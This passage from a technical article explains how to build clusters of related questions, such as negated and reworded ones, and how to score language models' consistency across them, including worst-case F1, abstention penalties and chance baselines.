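| Break, Perturb, Build | Low, plus checking | Uneven | 85% to 90% valid in samples | Only those with a rule |
| Language-model variants | Low, plus checking | Usually fluent, sometimes too easy | Varies widely, so people must check | Anything the instructions can describe |
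| Pure logic | Very low | Poor | Certain | All six, in long combinations |

Workers took a median of 31 seconds to check a question from Break, Perturb, Build, and three people checked each one. At that rate, checking a thousand questions takes about 26 hours. This is within the 17 to 50 hours that experts need to write a thousand edits, so most of the saving comes from using crowd workers instead of experts.

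For a builder with complete records, a knowledge base is the best choice because a program can compute every answer set, even for negated questions. For questions about a passage, a sensible compromise is to have a language model draft the edits and people check every one. Checking doesn't necessarily discard many edits. Ten experts reviewed altered tasks for *TrustDABench* (2026), a test of data analysis, and about 86% of the tasks met the requirement that at least 90% of votes be "valid".

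### Choices for the builder

Ideally, every cluster has the same number of questions. Clusters in *Break, Perturb, Build* average 11.1 questions for DROP but 2.6 for HotpotQA, including the original, so the all-correct rates for the two datasets are not directly comparable. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by giving each of its 350 clusters one base question and four rewrites. Five questions can cover several relations and are still few enough for people to check.

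The mix of relations can change the result as much as the choice of model. In Gu and Chen's test, GPT-5.4-mini answered both the base question and its rewrite correctly in 98.7% of cases when the rewrite only switched to the passive voice, but in 72.4% when it was a contrapositive. A contrapositive turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". A test made mostly of passive-voice rewrites would have made the model look almost perfectly consistent. Automatic methods tend to produce whichever edits are easiest. In Break, Perturb, Build, 92% of the edits to DROP questions add a comparison. Test builders should set the mix in advance and report a score for each relation.

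Questions combined by intersection or union also need related topics. Paleka and colleagues warn against questions that combine SpaceX's value with Sri Lanka's rice production. For each rule that combined separate questions, they had a language model rate 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and kept the 200 it rated highest.

Builders must also decide whether an edit has to change the answer. If no edit does, a system can pass by repeating its first answer. A system can also pass by switching its answer whenever the wording changes, if every edit to a yes-or-no question reverses the answer. A cluster with both kinds of edit catches both strategies. Gu and Chen include both, and when they negate a question that has no definite answer, they keep "cannot be determined" as the answer.

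Answers to negated questions can be ambiguous. One of Gu and Chen's rewrites is "Is the ground not wet?", and the expected answer is "no" because the ground is wet. But many people would say "no" to mean that it isn't wet. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) adds that a negated question can bias a model toward agreeing with the questioner, so its test also uses less leading phrasings, such as "Is it false that…?"

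Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that even the choice of negative word matters. They used grammatical rules to write 126,756 negated questions, and a language-model judge rejected 17% of them. Most of the rejected questions used "never", because "What is never the capital of India?" adds a claim about all times. A question like "What is not the capital of Spain?" also has countless correct answers, so Yoon and colleagues score whether the answer changes. A change is weak evidence if the original question has several answers. For example, if a woman has two sons, a system might name one when asked who her son is, and the other when asked who is not her son. The second answer is wrong even though it differs from the first. For one of their sources, Yoon and colleagues therefore kept only questions with exactly one answer.

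One way to check for ambiguity is to have two people answer each question without seeing the answer key, and to rewrite any question they disagree on.

An answer key can become wrong when facts change. If a cluster asks which Paris-born pianists are alive and which are not, one death makes both keys out of date. Editing a passage avoids this problem because the passage fixes the facts. Without a passage, every question in the cluster should state the same date. Builders should also save a dated copy of their source and recheck the answers before reusing the test. Forecasting questions already include a date by which the outcome will be known, and when Paleka and colleagues combine two of them, they can give the new question the later date.

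## Asking the questions and scoring the cluster

The same model can look more or less consistent on the same cluster depending on whether the prompt includes its earlier answers, how often it answers and what the grader accepts.

### Separate sessions or one conversation

In separate sessions, the system answers each question without access to its earlier answers. In a shared session, it can make later answers consistent with earlier ones, even if the earlier ones were wrong.

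*Time as Structure* compares asking its six legal questions in separate calls with asking them all in one prompt, using seven test cases. With separate calls, GPT-5.4's answers contradicted each other on four of the seven cases. With one prompt, they never did, but its correct verdicts on whether the claim was in time fell from five to four. Answers from Gemma 4, a small open model, also stopped contradicting each other, and its correct verdicts fell from four of six to two of seven. These results show that contradictions can disappear without any gain in correct answers, but seven cases are too few to show that a shared prompt makes models less accurate.

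In a conversation, a mistake in one answer can also spread to later answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models relied too heavily on their own earlier replies in about 14% of conversation turns. In one example, a model repeated an invented fact about a novel from turn to turn. In *HalluHard* (2026), a multi-turn test for false statements, models' later answers repeated some of the incorrect references from their first answers.

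The order of the questions then matters. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 sometimes answered the same question differently in different conversations, generally more often when the conversation stayed on one topic, as a cluster does. According to *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), the influence of earlier answers varies between models, and even between system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), so testers cannot apply the same correction every time.

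Separate sessions are therefore the better default. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) puts a single question and all the information the model needs in each request, and never includes an earlier answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), which tests models on the US law school admission exam, uses a separate call for each question, even when questions share a passage. Testers of a retrieval system can also hold the passages fixed, as *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) does by collecting them before any model answers. This isolates the reading step but hides failures caused by searching differently for each question, so the full system needs testing too.

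Shared sessions are still worth testing if people will use the system in conversation. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) replayed users' last messages without the earlier turns and found that the answer changed materially in 44.7% of cases, after weighting. Many of those messages presumably needed the context, whereas questions in a cluster should make sense alone. A tester can run the cluster as a conversation in several random orders and report that score separately.

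### How many times to ask

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one run may not be typical. Setting the randomness to zero doesn't fully solve this. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, cites evidence that outputs vary even under settings meant to prevent it, and runs every configuration three times.

If the cluster is run more than once, the tester should take the lowest score in each run and then average those scores. Suppose a cluster has two questions, and the system gets only the first right in one run and only the second right in the next. The lowest score is 0 in both runs, so the cluster scores 0. If the tester instead averages each question over the runs and then takes the lowest average, the cluster scores 0.5, even though neither run produced two correct answers.

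A stricter rule requires the right answer in every run. On *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a set of 100 commonsense puzzles, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, averaged 80.3% accuracy and answered 74.0% of the puzzles correctly in every run. The paper lists ten runs per question but also reports 300 responses for 100 questions, which implies three. The difference matters because an every-run score cannot rise as runs are added. A system that gets a question wrong 20% of the time has a 51% chance of answering it correctly in all of three runs and an 11% chance in all of ten.

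More runs also do less for precision than more clusters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. Applied to *M* clusters with *K* runs each, the variance of the average worst-case score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{clusters}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)$$

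Suppose the variance is 0.15 between clusters and 0.05 between runs of the same cluster. With 100 clusters, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points after one run and 4.0 after five, and more runs cannot bring it below 3.9. With 200 clusters and one run, it is 3.2. Three to five runs are enough to see roughly how unstable a system is. Beyond that, adding clusters is a better use of the budget than adding runs.

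The margin of error should be calculated with the cluster as the unit, because a model tends to get the questions in a cluster right or wrong together. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of conflicts between what a model remembers and what it reads, resamples all versions of a question together for this reason. *Time as Structure* treats the sample size as seven for a set of 427 test items made by shifting dates in the same seven cases.

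Repeating a question shows how much the answers vary at random, but it can't reveal an error that the system makes every time. If a model wrongly answers in every run that David Fray was born in Paris, only the answer key or a related question can expose the error.

Strong models often make such errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and collected eight answers to each problem. If *n* of the answers are wrong, and *n<sub>a</sub>* of those give the particular wrong answer *a*, the chance that two of the wrong answers match is

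$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if four of five wrong answers are "12" and the other is "15", *C* is 0.6. Reasoning raised the average *C* in all ten comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, it rose from 0.59 to 0.77 for the larger model. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, but the remaining errors were more alike. *C* also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems the model got wrong at least twice in each mode, so a change in which problems remained doesn't fully explain the increase.

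Other evidence from 2026 mostly agrees. Ku sampled five answers to each of 1,037 exam questions, and the six stronger models gave the same letter all five times on 89% to 95% of them. Their errors are only partly deterministic, although Ku concludes that they are deterministic. GPT-5 missed about 28 questions on its first attempt, and a majority vote over its five answers corrected 18 of them. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), three extra samples all repeated the original mistake in four of nine DeepSeek errors and two of eight Claude Sonnet errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares runs by different people on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. GPT-4.1 was unanimously wrong for everyone who ran it on 28% of the questions.

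### Matching answers to the key

In the closed setting, matching answers is simple because the system picks from the tester's own list. In the open setting, a grader has to decide whether "A. Queffélec" refers to Anne Queffélec, and a grader that is too strict can fail a whole cluster because a name is written differently.

*KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a test with long lists as answers, scores them in stages. A program first standardizes capitalization, spacing and final punctuation and looks for matches with the answer key. A language model then judges only the unmatched names, and can accept aliases, abbreviations and translations. Finally, the program pairs returned names with names in the key, using each name at most once. This prevents a system from earning credit twice by listing both "Anne Queffélec" and "Queffélec".

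*Don't Pick a Winner* matches answers using fixed rules that accept any alias in Wikidata, an answer up to three words longer than the correct name, and an answer that forms part of a correct name. For "Anne Queffélec", the last rule accepts "Queffélec", but as written it would also accept "Anne". For long replies, a language model first extracts the short answer without seeing the correct one, so it can't bias the extraction toward it.

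Language-model judges have known biases, including a preference for longer answers, and *MARO* cites a study in which their verdicts changed between identical calls. If a judge accepts a name under one question and rejects it under the next, it adds an inconsistency that didn't come from the model being tested. Testers can prevent this by storing each verdict and reusing it wherever the same pair of names appears.

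Some replies contain no usable answer. *Composition Collapse* (2026) marks these as wrong, along with answers that omit a required part. Althoubi recommends reporting, next to every accuracy figure, the share of questions that received a usable answer, because a formatting problem can otherwise look like a lack of ability.

If a question has no correct answer and the system returns an empty list, the formula for F1 divides zero by zero, and the natural convention is to award 1. If the system returns any name for such a question, F1 is zero.

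### Scoring "I don't know"

The simplest rule scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. *Composition Collapse* does this for facts a model could have learned, and accepts an abstention only when the model could not know the answer, as with questions about invented people. However, this rule rewards guessing, because a guess can gain marks but never lose any.

Other schemes penalize wrong answers. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares marking schemes for multiple-choice tests, including one that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1/(*N* − 1) for a wrong answer, where *N* is the number of options. With four options, a blind guess gains 1 point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point otherwise, so its average score is zero. *Don't Pick a Winner* subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones.

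In general, if a wrong answer costs *L* points and an abstention scores 0, a system with probability *p* of being right gains by answering only when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 3 points, a system should therefore answer only when it is more than 75% confident. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) states such rules to models in several ways. One version gives 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer, which sets the same threshold without a penalty. Testers should tell the system which rule they are using.

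Counting abstentions as errors can reverse a ranking. In *Time as Structure*, one method has a model extract dates from a judgment, then uses ordinary code to calculate the deadline. The code abstains if it can't tell which date to count from. The method abstained on about a third of the 427 items. On the items that both methods answered, it was right 90.2% of the time, against 61.2% for the same model answering directly. With abstentions counted as errors, it scored 60.4% and direct answering scored 64.6%.

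Abstentions and errors affect the user differently. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the lowest score in a cluster shows whether the system answered everything correctly, abstained at least once but made no errors, or made an error. Averaging these scores would hide these differences, so testers should report the share of clusters in each group.

### The worst-case formula

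Suppose a cluster *Q* has *n* questions. For question *i*, let *g<sub>i</sub>* be the correct answer set and *p<sub>i</sub>* the set the system returns. Zhong and colleagues define the cluster's worst-case score as

$$F_1^R(Q) = \min_{1 \le i \le n} F_1(p_i, g_i)$$

The score for a test with *M* clusters is the average:

$$F_1^R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} F_1^R(Q_j)$$

Exact match or precision at 10 can take the place of F1.

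Suppose the only pianists in the world are the six whom Zhong and colleagues name as answers in the pianist cluster. The table gives the answer key and the answers of two invented systems, with the F1 of each list in brackets.

| | Q1: classical, born in Paris | Q2: any pianist born in Paris | Q3: classical, not born in Paris | Mean F1 | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Maisky, Queffélec | Amy, Helffer, Maisky, Queffélec | Fray, Watts | | |
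| System A | Queffélec (0.67) | Helffer, Queffélec (0.67) | Fray (0.67) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| System B | Maisky, Queffélec (1) | Amy, Helffer, Maisky, Queffélec (1) | Maisky, Queffélec (0) | 0.67 | 0 |

System A finds half the names for every question and returns no wrong ones. System B answers perfectly except when a question contains the word "not", which it ignores. Their average scores are identical, but A has the higher worst-case score. A person who never asks negated questions would still prefer B.

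### All-correct rates and thresholds

With exact match as the standard, the all-correct rate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ \prod_{i \in Q_j} \mathbf{1}[p_i = g_i]$$

The symbol **1**[…] is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. Systems A and B both score zero here. Almost every system would score zero for long lists, so Geva and colleagues count an answer as correct if its F1 is at least 0.8.

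A threshold gives an easily read result, the share of clusters passed, but a small difference near the cutoff can decide whether a cluster passes. Suppose the cutoff is an F1 of 0.8. If the key has 20 names, a system that finds 14 and adds no wrong ones passes with an F1 of 0.82, but one that finds 13 fails with 0.79. If the key has two names, a system that finds both and adds a wrong one still passes with exactly 0.8, but one that misses a name fails with 0.67. The worst-case F1 avoids these jumps, but it doesn't show how many clusters were good enough to use.

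### Worst accuracy over answer orderings

A cluster can also consist of one multiple-choice question with its options in different orders. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, define worst accuracy for this case. If *a* is the correct answer and *m<sub>j</sub>* is the model's answer under ordering *j*, then over *R* orderings

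$$\text{worst accuracy} = \prod_{j=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}[m_j = a]$$

They proposed it because an average accuracy of 0.5 could come from a model that always answers the same half of the questions correctly or from one that answers every question correctly half the time. They also compared it with an earlier measure, strong accuracy. Strong accuracy is zero if the model gets the original ordering wrong, and otherwise equals the share of orderings for which the model gives the same answer.

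| Answers under four orderings | Average accuracy | Strong accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right, wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wrong, right, right, right | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, right, right, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A question with four answer options has 24 possible orderings, and one with five has 120. Goliakova and colleagues tested ten small models on 17 tasks and found that testers rarely need every ordering. Rotating the options gives only four orderings for a four-option question, and a model's worst accuracy across the rotations closely predicted how often its answer changed across all possible orderings (R² above 0.9).

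The effect of reordering the options depends on the model and the test. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffling the options cut GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, though on only 48 questions. Ku found no significant change in accuracy in any of eight reasoning models when the options were shuffled. Reordering doesn't change the question's meaning, so a perfect worst accuracy across orderings is no evidence that a model can handle a negated or missing constraint.

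### Broken rules and compatibility

The remaining scores need no answer key. One is the share of logical rules that the answers break. Two rules apply to the pianist cluster: every name under Q1 must appear under Q2, and no name may appear under both Q2 and Q3. System B breaks one of the two by listing Maisky and Queffélec under both Q2 and Q3. A third rule, that Q1 and Q3 share no names, follows from these two, so counting it would penalize the same mistake twice. *Time as Structure* likewise leaves out of its score a rule that follows from its others.

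Reporting each rule separately can help locate a fault. In separate sessions, GPT-5.4's verdicts always agreed with its own count of the days late. All its contradictions involved the dates or the subtraction.

The other score is for compatibility. Salla and colleagues write their test of it as a single formula,

$$\phi(P) \wedge \psi(q_1, a_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \psi(q_n, a_n)$$

where *φ(P)* represents the facts given to the model, *ψ(q<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>)* represents what its answer to question *i* commits it to, and ∧ means "and". The score is the share of clusters for which some possible state of the world makes the whole formula true. Errors in translating answers into logic can create false contradictions or hide real ones, as Salla and colleagues acknowledge.

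Two more invented systems show that compatibility guarantees little. System C reverses the birthplaces, putting Fray and Watts in Paris and everyone else elsewhere, so it lists Fray and Watts under Q1 and Q2, and Maisky and Queffélec under Q3. System D answers Q1 and Q3 perfectly but leaves Amy and Helffer out of its answer to Q2.

| System | Mean F1 | Worst-case F1 | Every F1 at least 0.8? | Rules broken | Can all answers be true together? |
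|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.67 | No | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| B | 0.67 | 0 | No | 1 of 2 | No |
| C | 0 | 0 | No | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| D | 0.89 | 0.67 | No | 0 of 2 | Yes |

System C's answers are all completely wrong but don't contradict each other. System B's answers do, even though two of the three are perfect. System D has one wrong answer, which creates no contradiction because the other two questions concern only classical pianists and so don't constrain where Amy and Helffer were born.

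A system can also avoid contradictions by answering "unknown". In the scheme of Salla and colleagues, that answer adds nothing to the formula, so a model that always gave it would score perfectly on compatibility. They therefore checked that their method hadn't raised the share of "unknown" answers, which stayed between 17% and 19%. Anyone who reports compatibility should also report this share.

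Higher consistency can accompany more errors. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures how consistently models apply a medical concept across related prompts. Among models with equal scores on a medical benchmark, the more consistent ones were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where the model was more vulnerable.

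### How cluster size and sampling affect the minimum

Adding a question to a cluster can lower the cluster's minimum score but never raise it. When Geva and colleagues added the DROP questions for which they knew only the answer's type or a limit on its value, the share of clusters that one model answered entirely correctly fell from 35.7% to 33.7%.

If clusters differ in size, testers can rescore the larger ones at a common size. If a system answers *c* of *n* questions correctly, the chance that *k* of them chosen at random are all correct is

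$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A system that answers four of five questions correctly scores 0 on the full cluster but 0.4 on groups of three, because four of the ten possible groups exclude the question it got wrong. For F1, the tester can take the minimum score in each group of three and average those minimums.

The minimum also depends only on the lowest-scoring answer. Systems B and C both have a worst-case score of 0, even though B fails one question and C fails three. Improving C to match B would not change its worst-case score, so any report should also include the average.

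Finally, the lowest score in a cluster is only the lowest among the questions asked. The three pianist constraints allow 19 questions with at least one positive constraint, but the published cluster contains only three. RoMQA samples at most five questions per cluster, while a cluster with ten constraints allows more than 4,000 questions of up to four constraints each, although many of these would be redundant or unnatural.

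If a system would fail two of the 19 pianist questions, a random sample of three has a 70% chance of missing both failures. A worst-case score therefore tends to overstate how well a system does on its true worst question. Chance errors and bad labels lower the score, so it is not a strict upper limit.

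## How much of the drop comes from chance and bad labels

A drop alone does not prove that a system is inconsistent. The worst-case score will be lower than the per-question score even if errors fall on questions at random, because each cluster has several chances to contain an error. If a system answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it answers all *n* questions in a cluster correctly with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. The table applies this to a system with 90% accuracy.

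| Questions per cluster | All-correct rate | Drop, in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.0% | 9.0 | 90% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 17.1 | 81% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 31.0 | 66% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 55.1 | 39% |

The drop also varies with accuracy. With three questions per cluster and independent errors, it is 34 points at 40% accuracy, 38 points at 60% and 17 points at 90%. A system that improves from 40% to 60% therefore shows a larger drop, even though its all-correct rate rises from 6% to 22%. The share kept rises steadily with accuracy, since it equals *p*<sup>*n*−1</sup> when errors are independent, so a small share may reflect low accuracy rather than how the errors are distributed. To compare systems of different accuracy, a tester needs to know what chance alone would produce for each.

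### When some clusters are harder than others

In practice, errors are rarely independent. A system may answer questions about French pianists far more accurately than questions about Chicago linebackers, so its errors are concentrated in certain clusters. Suppose its accuracy is 100% in half the clusters and 60% in the other half. Its overall accuracy is 80%, and with four questions per cluster it answers 56% of clusters entirely correctly, compared with the 41% expected if errors were independent.

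The beta-binomial model describes this bunching more generally. It gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use it for repeated attempts at the same problem, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, use it for questions that share a passage. The average accuracy is α/(α+β), and the correlation between getting one question right and getting another in the same cluster right is

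$$\rho = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

The chance that all *n* answers are correct is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\times\frac{\alpha+1}{\alpha+\beta+1}\times\dots\times\frac{\alpha+n-1}{\alpha+\beta+n-1}$$

With an average accuracy of 0.8 and a correlation of one third, α is 1.6 and β is 0.4. For four questions, the factors are 0.8, 0.867, 0.9 and 0.92, which multiply to 0.574. Each factor is higher than the one before because a correct answer is evidence that the cluster is easy. The next table shows how the result changes with the correlation.

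| Correlation within clusters | All-correct rate for four questions at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.410 |
| 0.1 | 0.466 |
| 0.2 | 0.516 |
| One third | 0.574 |
| 1 (all right or all wrong) | 0.800 |

Differences in difficulty within a cluster have the opposite effect, lowering the all-correct rate below *p<sup>n</sup>*. If a system always answers two questions correctly and answers a third, which is negated, correctly 70% of the time, its average accuracy is 90%. Its all-correct rate is 70%, slightly below the 72.9% that *p<sup>n</sup>* predicts. Real tests contain both kinds of difference, so *p<sup>n</sup>* is only a reference point. A system's all-correct rate can be higher because some topics are easy, or lower because one type of question is hard.

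### RoMQA with gold evidence

Zhong and colleagues trained one system to read gold evidence, so none of its errors come from the search. In the closed setting, it returned exactly the right answer set for 71.5% of test questions, but did so for every question in only 38.2% of clusters. This 33-point drop is not strong evidence of inconsistency, because independent errors would produce one at least as large. They would give an all-correct rate of 36.6% with three questions per cluster and 26.1% with four.

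How much better the model did depends on the size of the clusters. If they all had three questions, the surplus would be 1.6 points, which is hardly more than the worst-case figure's standard deviation of 1.2 points over five training runs. The correlation within clusters would be about 0.04 under the beta-binomial model. If they all had four questions, the surplus would be 12 points and the correlation about 0.22. The average is probably closer to four, judging by the training data, but Zhong and colleagues do not publish the distribution of cluster sizes for the test set.

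The comparison shows that the fall from 71.5% to 38.2% is no larger than scattered errors would cause. It doesn't show that the system is dependable, since a user who needs every answer in a cluster to be right would get at least one wrong answer 62% of the time. Nor does it show that the system handles every constraint equally well. If clusters are of equal size, the system answered about 54% of the questions correctly in the clusters where it made an error, but a tester can't tell from the averages which questions those were. The system might have failed most of the negated questions and offset this with perfect scores on easy topics. To find out, a tester needs the score for every question, labeled with its cluster and type.

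### A drop with no change in behavior

Scores for lists of answers can fall for another reason. Zhong and colleagues include a baseline that selects all 100 candidates for every question. If *k* of the 100 are correct, it scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{k+100}$$

This baseline ignores the question, yet its F1 still falls from 33.5 per question to 12.8 in the worst case, solely because *k* varies within clusters. Suppose that 7 of the candidates are classical pianists born in Paris, 20 are pianists of any kind born in Paris, and 40 are classical pianists born elsewhere. Selecting everyone scores 0.13, 0.33 and 0.57 on the three questions, so the average is 0.35 and the worst case is 0.13. If each question had 20 correct candidates, every score would be 0.33 and there would be no drop.

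The baseline's drop of 20.7 points is not far below the 25.9 points that Zhong and colleagues' best retrieval system loses. We can't subtract one figure from the other, because a system that picks out some of the right names depends less on *k* than one that picks everybody. But the size of the answer set matters for real systems too. Zhong and colleagues found that, within a cluster, questions with more answers tend to be easier and questions with more constraints tend to be harder. Some of that difficulty is real, since a system has to check each extra constraint, but some comes from the measure, because one wrong name lowers F1 far more when the answer set has two members than when it has fifty.

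Papers that report a worst-case F1 should therefore also report the worst-case F1 of a trivial system on the same clusters. In the open setting, a system cannot select every candidate, so the trivial system could instead return the same list of famous names for every question.

### Relative consistency for pairs

Johnson and Marasović offer an exact comparison with chance for clusters of two questions whose answers are either right or wrong. They count all the ways a system's correct answers could be distributed across the pairs and calculate how often an equally accurate system would do no better.

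Suppose a test has *n* pairs, so 2*n* questions, and a system gets *a* questions right. The number of ways to place the correct answers is

$$M(a) = \binom{2n}{a}$$

To count the ways that give exactly *c* fully correct pairs, first choose those *c* pairs. They use up 2*c* correct answers. The remaining *a* − 2*c* must go to different pairs, or they would complete another one, and each can go to either question in its pair. This gives

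$$m(c,a) = \binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}$$

Dividing *m*(*c*, *a*) by *M*(*a*) gives the probability of exactly *c* fully correct pairs. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities for every possible number of pairs up to and including the number observed. With three pairs and four correct answers, for example, there are 15 arrangements. Twelve of them contain one fully correct pair and three contain two. A system with one correct pair therefore has a relative consistency of 80%, and a system with two has 100%. (The paper's abstract describes the reverse, the probability that an equally accurate model would do better, but its formula and examples use the definition given here.)

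Johnson and Marasović illustrate the measure with two models tested on 100 pairs. The first has 65% accuracy and gets 45% of pairs fully right, while the second has 75% accuracy and gets 55% fully right. The second is the better model to use, and the drop is 20 points for both. But if their errors were scattered at random, the first model would get about 42 pairs fully right and the second about 56. The first model is above its chance level, so its relative consistency is 93.0%, while the second is just below its own and has a relative consistency of 37.1%.

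These percentages measure how strong the evidence is, so they depend on the size of the test. With 1,000 pairs and the same accuracy and all-correct rates, the first model's relative consistency would be above 99.9% and the second's about 2%. To see how large the departure from chance is, a tester can calculate the correlation within pairs. If *C* is the all-correct rate, it is

$$\rho = \frac{C - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

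*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares the errors of vision models with those of people, makes the same kind of correction. Two observers who are each right on 95% of images will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of them even if their errors are independent, so raw agreement mostly reflects their accuracy. The corrected measure is zero when errors are independent. For Johnson and Marasović's two models it is 0.12 and −0.07, both small.

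#### Older results

Johnson and Marasović applied relative consistency to four of Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets. The task in the first row is to work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and the task in the second is to judge whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. The last column gives the result of applying the correlation formula to their figures.

| Task | Pairs | Accuracy | All-correct rate | Chance (*p*²) | Relative consistency | Correlation |
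|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD parsing | 150 | 55.3% | 17.3% | 30.6% | About 0% | −0.54 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 217 | 88.0% | 78.8% | 77.4% | 97.6% | 0.13 |
| ROPES | 974 | 40.1% | 17.6% | 16.1% | 97.8% | 0.06 |
| MC-TACO | 646 | 26.0% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 95.2% | 0.06 |

The parser and the ROPES model have almost the same all-correct rate, but the parser falls far below chance. It usually gets one sentence of a pair right and the other wrong, as it would if it gave both the same analysis despite their different structures. This is a real failure of consistency that the all-correct rate alone would not show. The other three models have high relative consistency but correlations close to zero. They are slightly more consistent than chance, and the tests are large enough to detect the difference.

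Relative consistency can also stay the same when a model's behavior changes. In 2021, Dua and colleagues trained models on ROPES with two methods designed to use whole groups of related questions. The better method raised accuracy from 65.7% to 76.6% and the all-correct rate from 52.1% to 64.7%. Johnson and Marasović approve because relative consistency stayed at 100%, but with 844 pairs it was already at its maximum before the change. The correlation between correctness on the two questions in a pair fell from about 0.40 to 0.34, so the model got more pairs fully right because its accuracy rose, not because it became more likely to get both questions right together.

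On small tests, relative consistency can jump when only a few answers change. In one comparison on CondaQA, it rose from 17% to 30% while the all-correct rate stayed at 42.9%, and Johnson and Marasović call this a large improvement. The reported percentages imply that the test had 196 pairs. If so, the whole rise came from the second model getting two fewer questions right.

#### Limits of the method

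Johnson and Marasović state that their formula treats all questions as equally difficult and ignores any biases in the data or the model. The first assumption fails in contrast sets, where edited questions are usually harder than the originals. For pairs, multiplying the two accuracies instead of squaring their average corrects this. Using Gardner and colleagues' separate scores, the chance level is then 15.5% for ROPES and 5.3% for MC-TACO, so both models beat chance by a little more than the table shows.

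The paper also has a formula for larger clusters, but Johnson and Marasović generally advise against it. The results are harder to interpret and slower to compute, and high consistency on two of the questions can make the whole cluster look consistent. They prefer pairs in which one question has a feature, such as a negation, and the other lacks it. They also warn that a model with high relative consistency at low accuracy may lose that consistency as its accuracy improves.

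### A permutation baseline for graded scores

Relative consistency applies only when each answer is scored as right or wrong. For graded scores such as F1 or precision at 10, a tester can estimate how much of the drop comes from chance by shuffling scores between clusters. *Graph-theoretic Inference for Random Effects in High-dimensional Studies* (2025) explains the reasoning for a general statistical test. If clusters have no effect, their labels are interchangeable, so every shuffle of the labels is equally likely and the real result should look like a typical shuffled one.

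The procedure has four steps.

1. Sort the questions into groups of similar difficulty, using features known before the test, such as the number of correct answers, the number of constraints and whether there is a negation.
2. Within each group, shuffle the system's scores among the questions. Every cluster keeps its size and its mix of easy and hard questions.
3. Take the lowest score in each shuffled cluster and average these minimums.
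4. Repeat a few thousand times. The average result is the chance baseline, and the spread of results shows how far the real score could differ from it by luck.

For example, suppose a system answers one broad and one narrow question in each of two clusters. It scores 0.9 and 0.7 in the first cluster and 0.5 and 0.3 in the second, so its per-question score is 0.6 and its worst-case score is 0.5. Swapping the two narrow scores gives clusters of 0.9 and 0.3, and of 0.5 and 0.7, with a worst-case score of 0.4. The two arrangements are equally likely, so the baseline is 0.45. The system's drop of 0.10 is smaller than the 0.15 expected by chance because its low scores fall in the same cluster.

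A chance baseline must keep the clusters fixed. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) measures how often two lists of cruxes, the points a conclusion depends on, fall in the same clusters. Many cruxes are alone in their cluster, which the two lists can never share, so the raw overlap depends heavily on cluster sizes. The paper's baseline keeps the clusters and shuffles only the labels that record which list each crux came from. A worst-case score also depends on cluster size, because larger clusters have lower minimums, and keeping the clusters fixed corrects for this in the same way.

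The baseline that selects every candidate shows why difficulty also matters. Its score on each question depends only on the number of correct candidates. If the tester shuffles scores only between questions with the same number of correct candidates, the chance baseline equals the observed 12.8. The method correctly attributes the whole drop to the size of the answer sets.

#### Reading the result

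If the real worst-case score is above the baseline, the system's low scores are concentrated in particular clusters, probably because it knows little about some topics. If the two are equal, the low scores are spread across clusters as chance predicts. If the real score is below the baseline, the low scores are spread over more clusters than chance predicts, which is the clearest sign of inconsistency. This can happen when a system gives the same answer to a question and its negation, so one of the two answers is always wrong.

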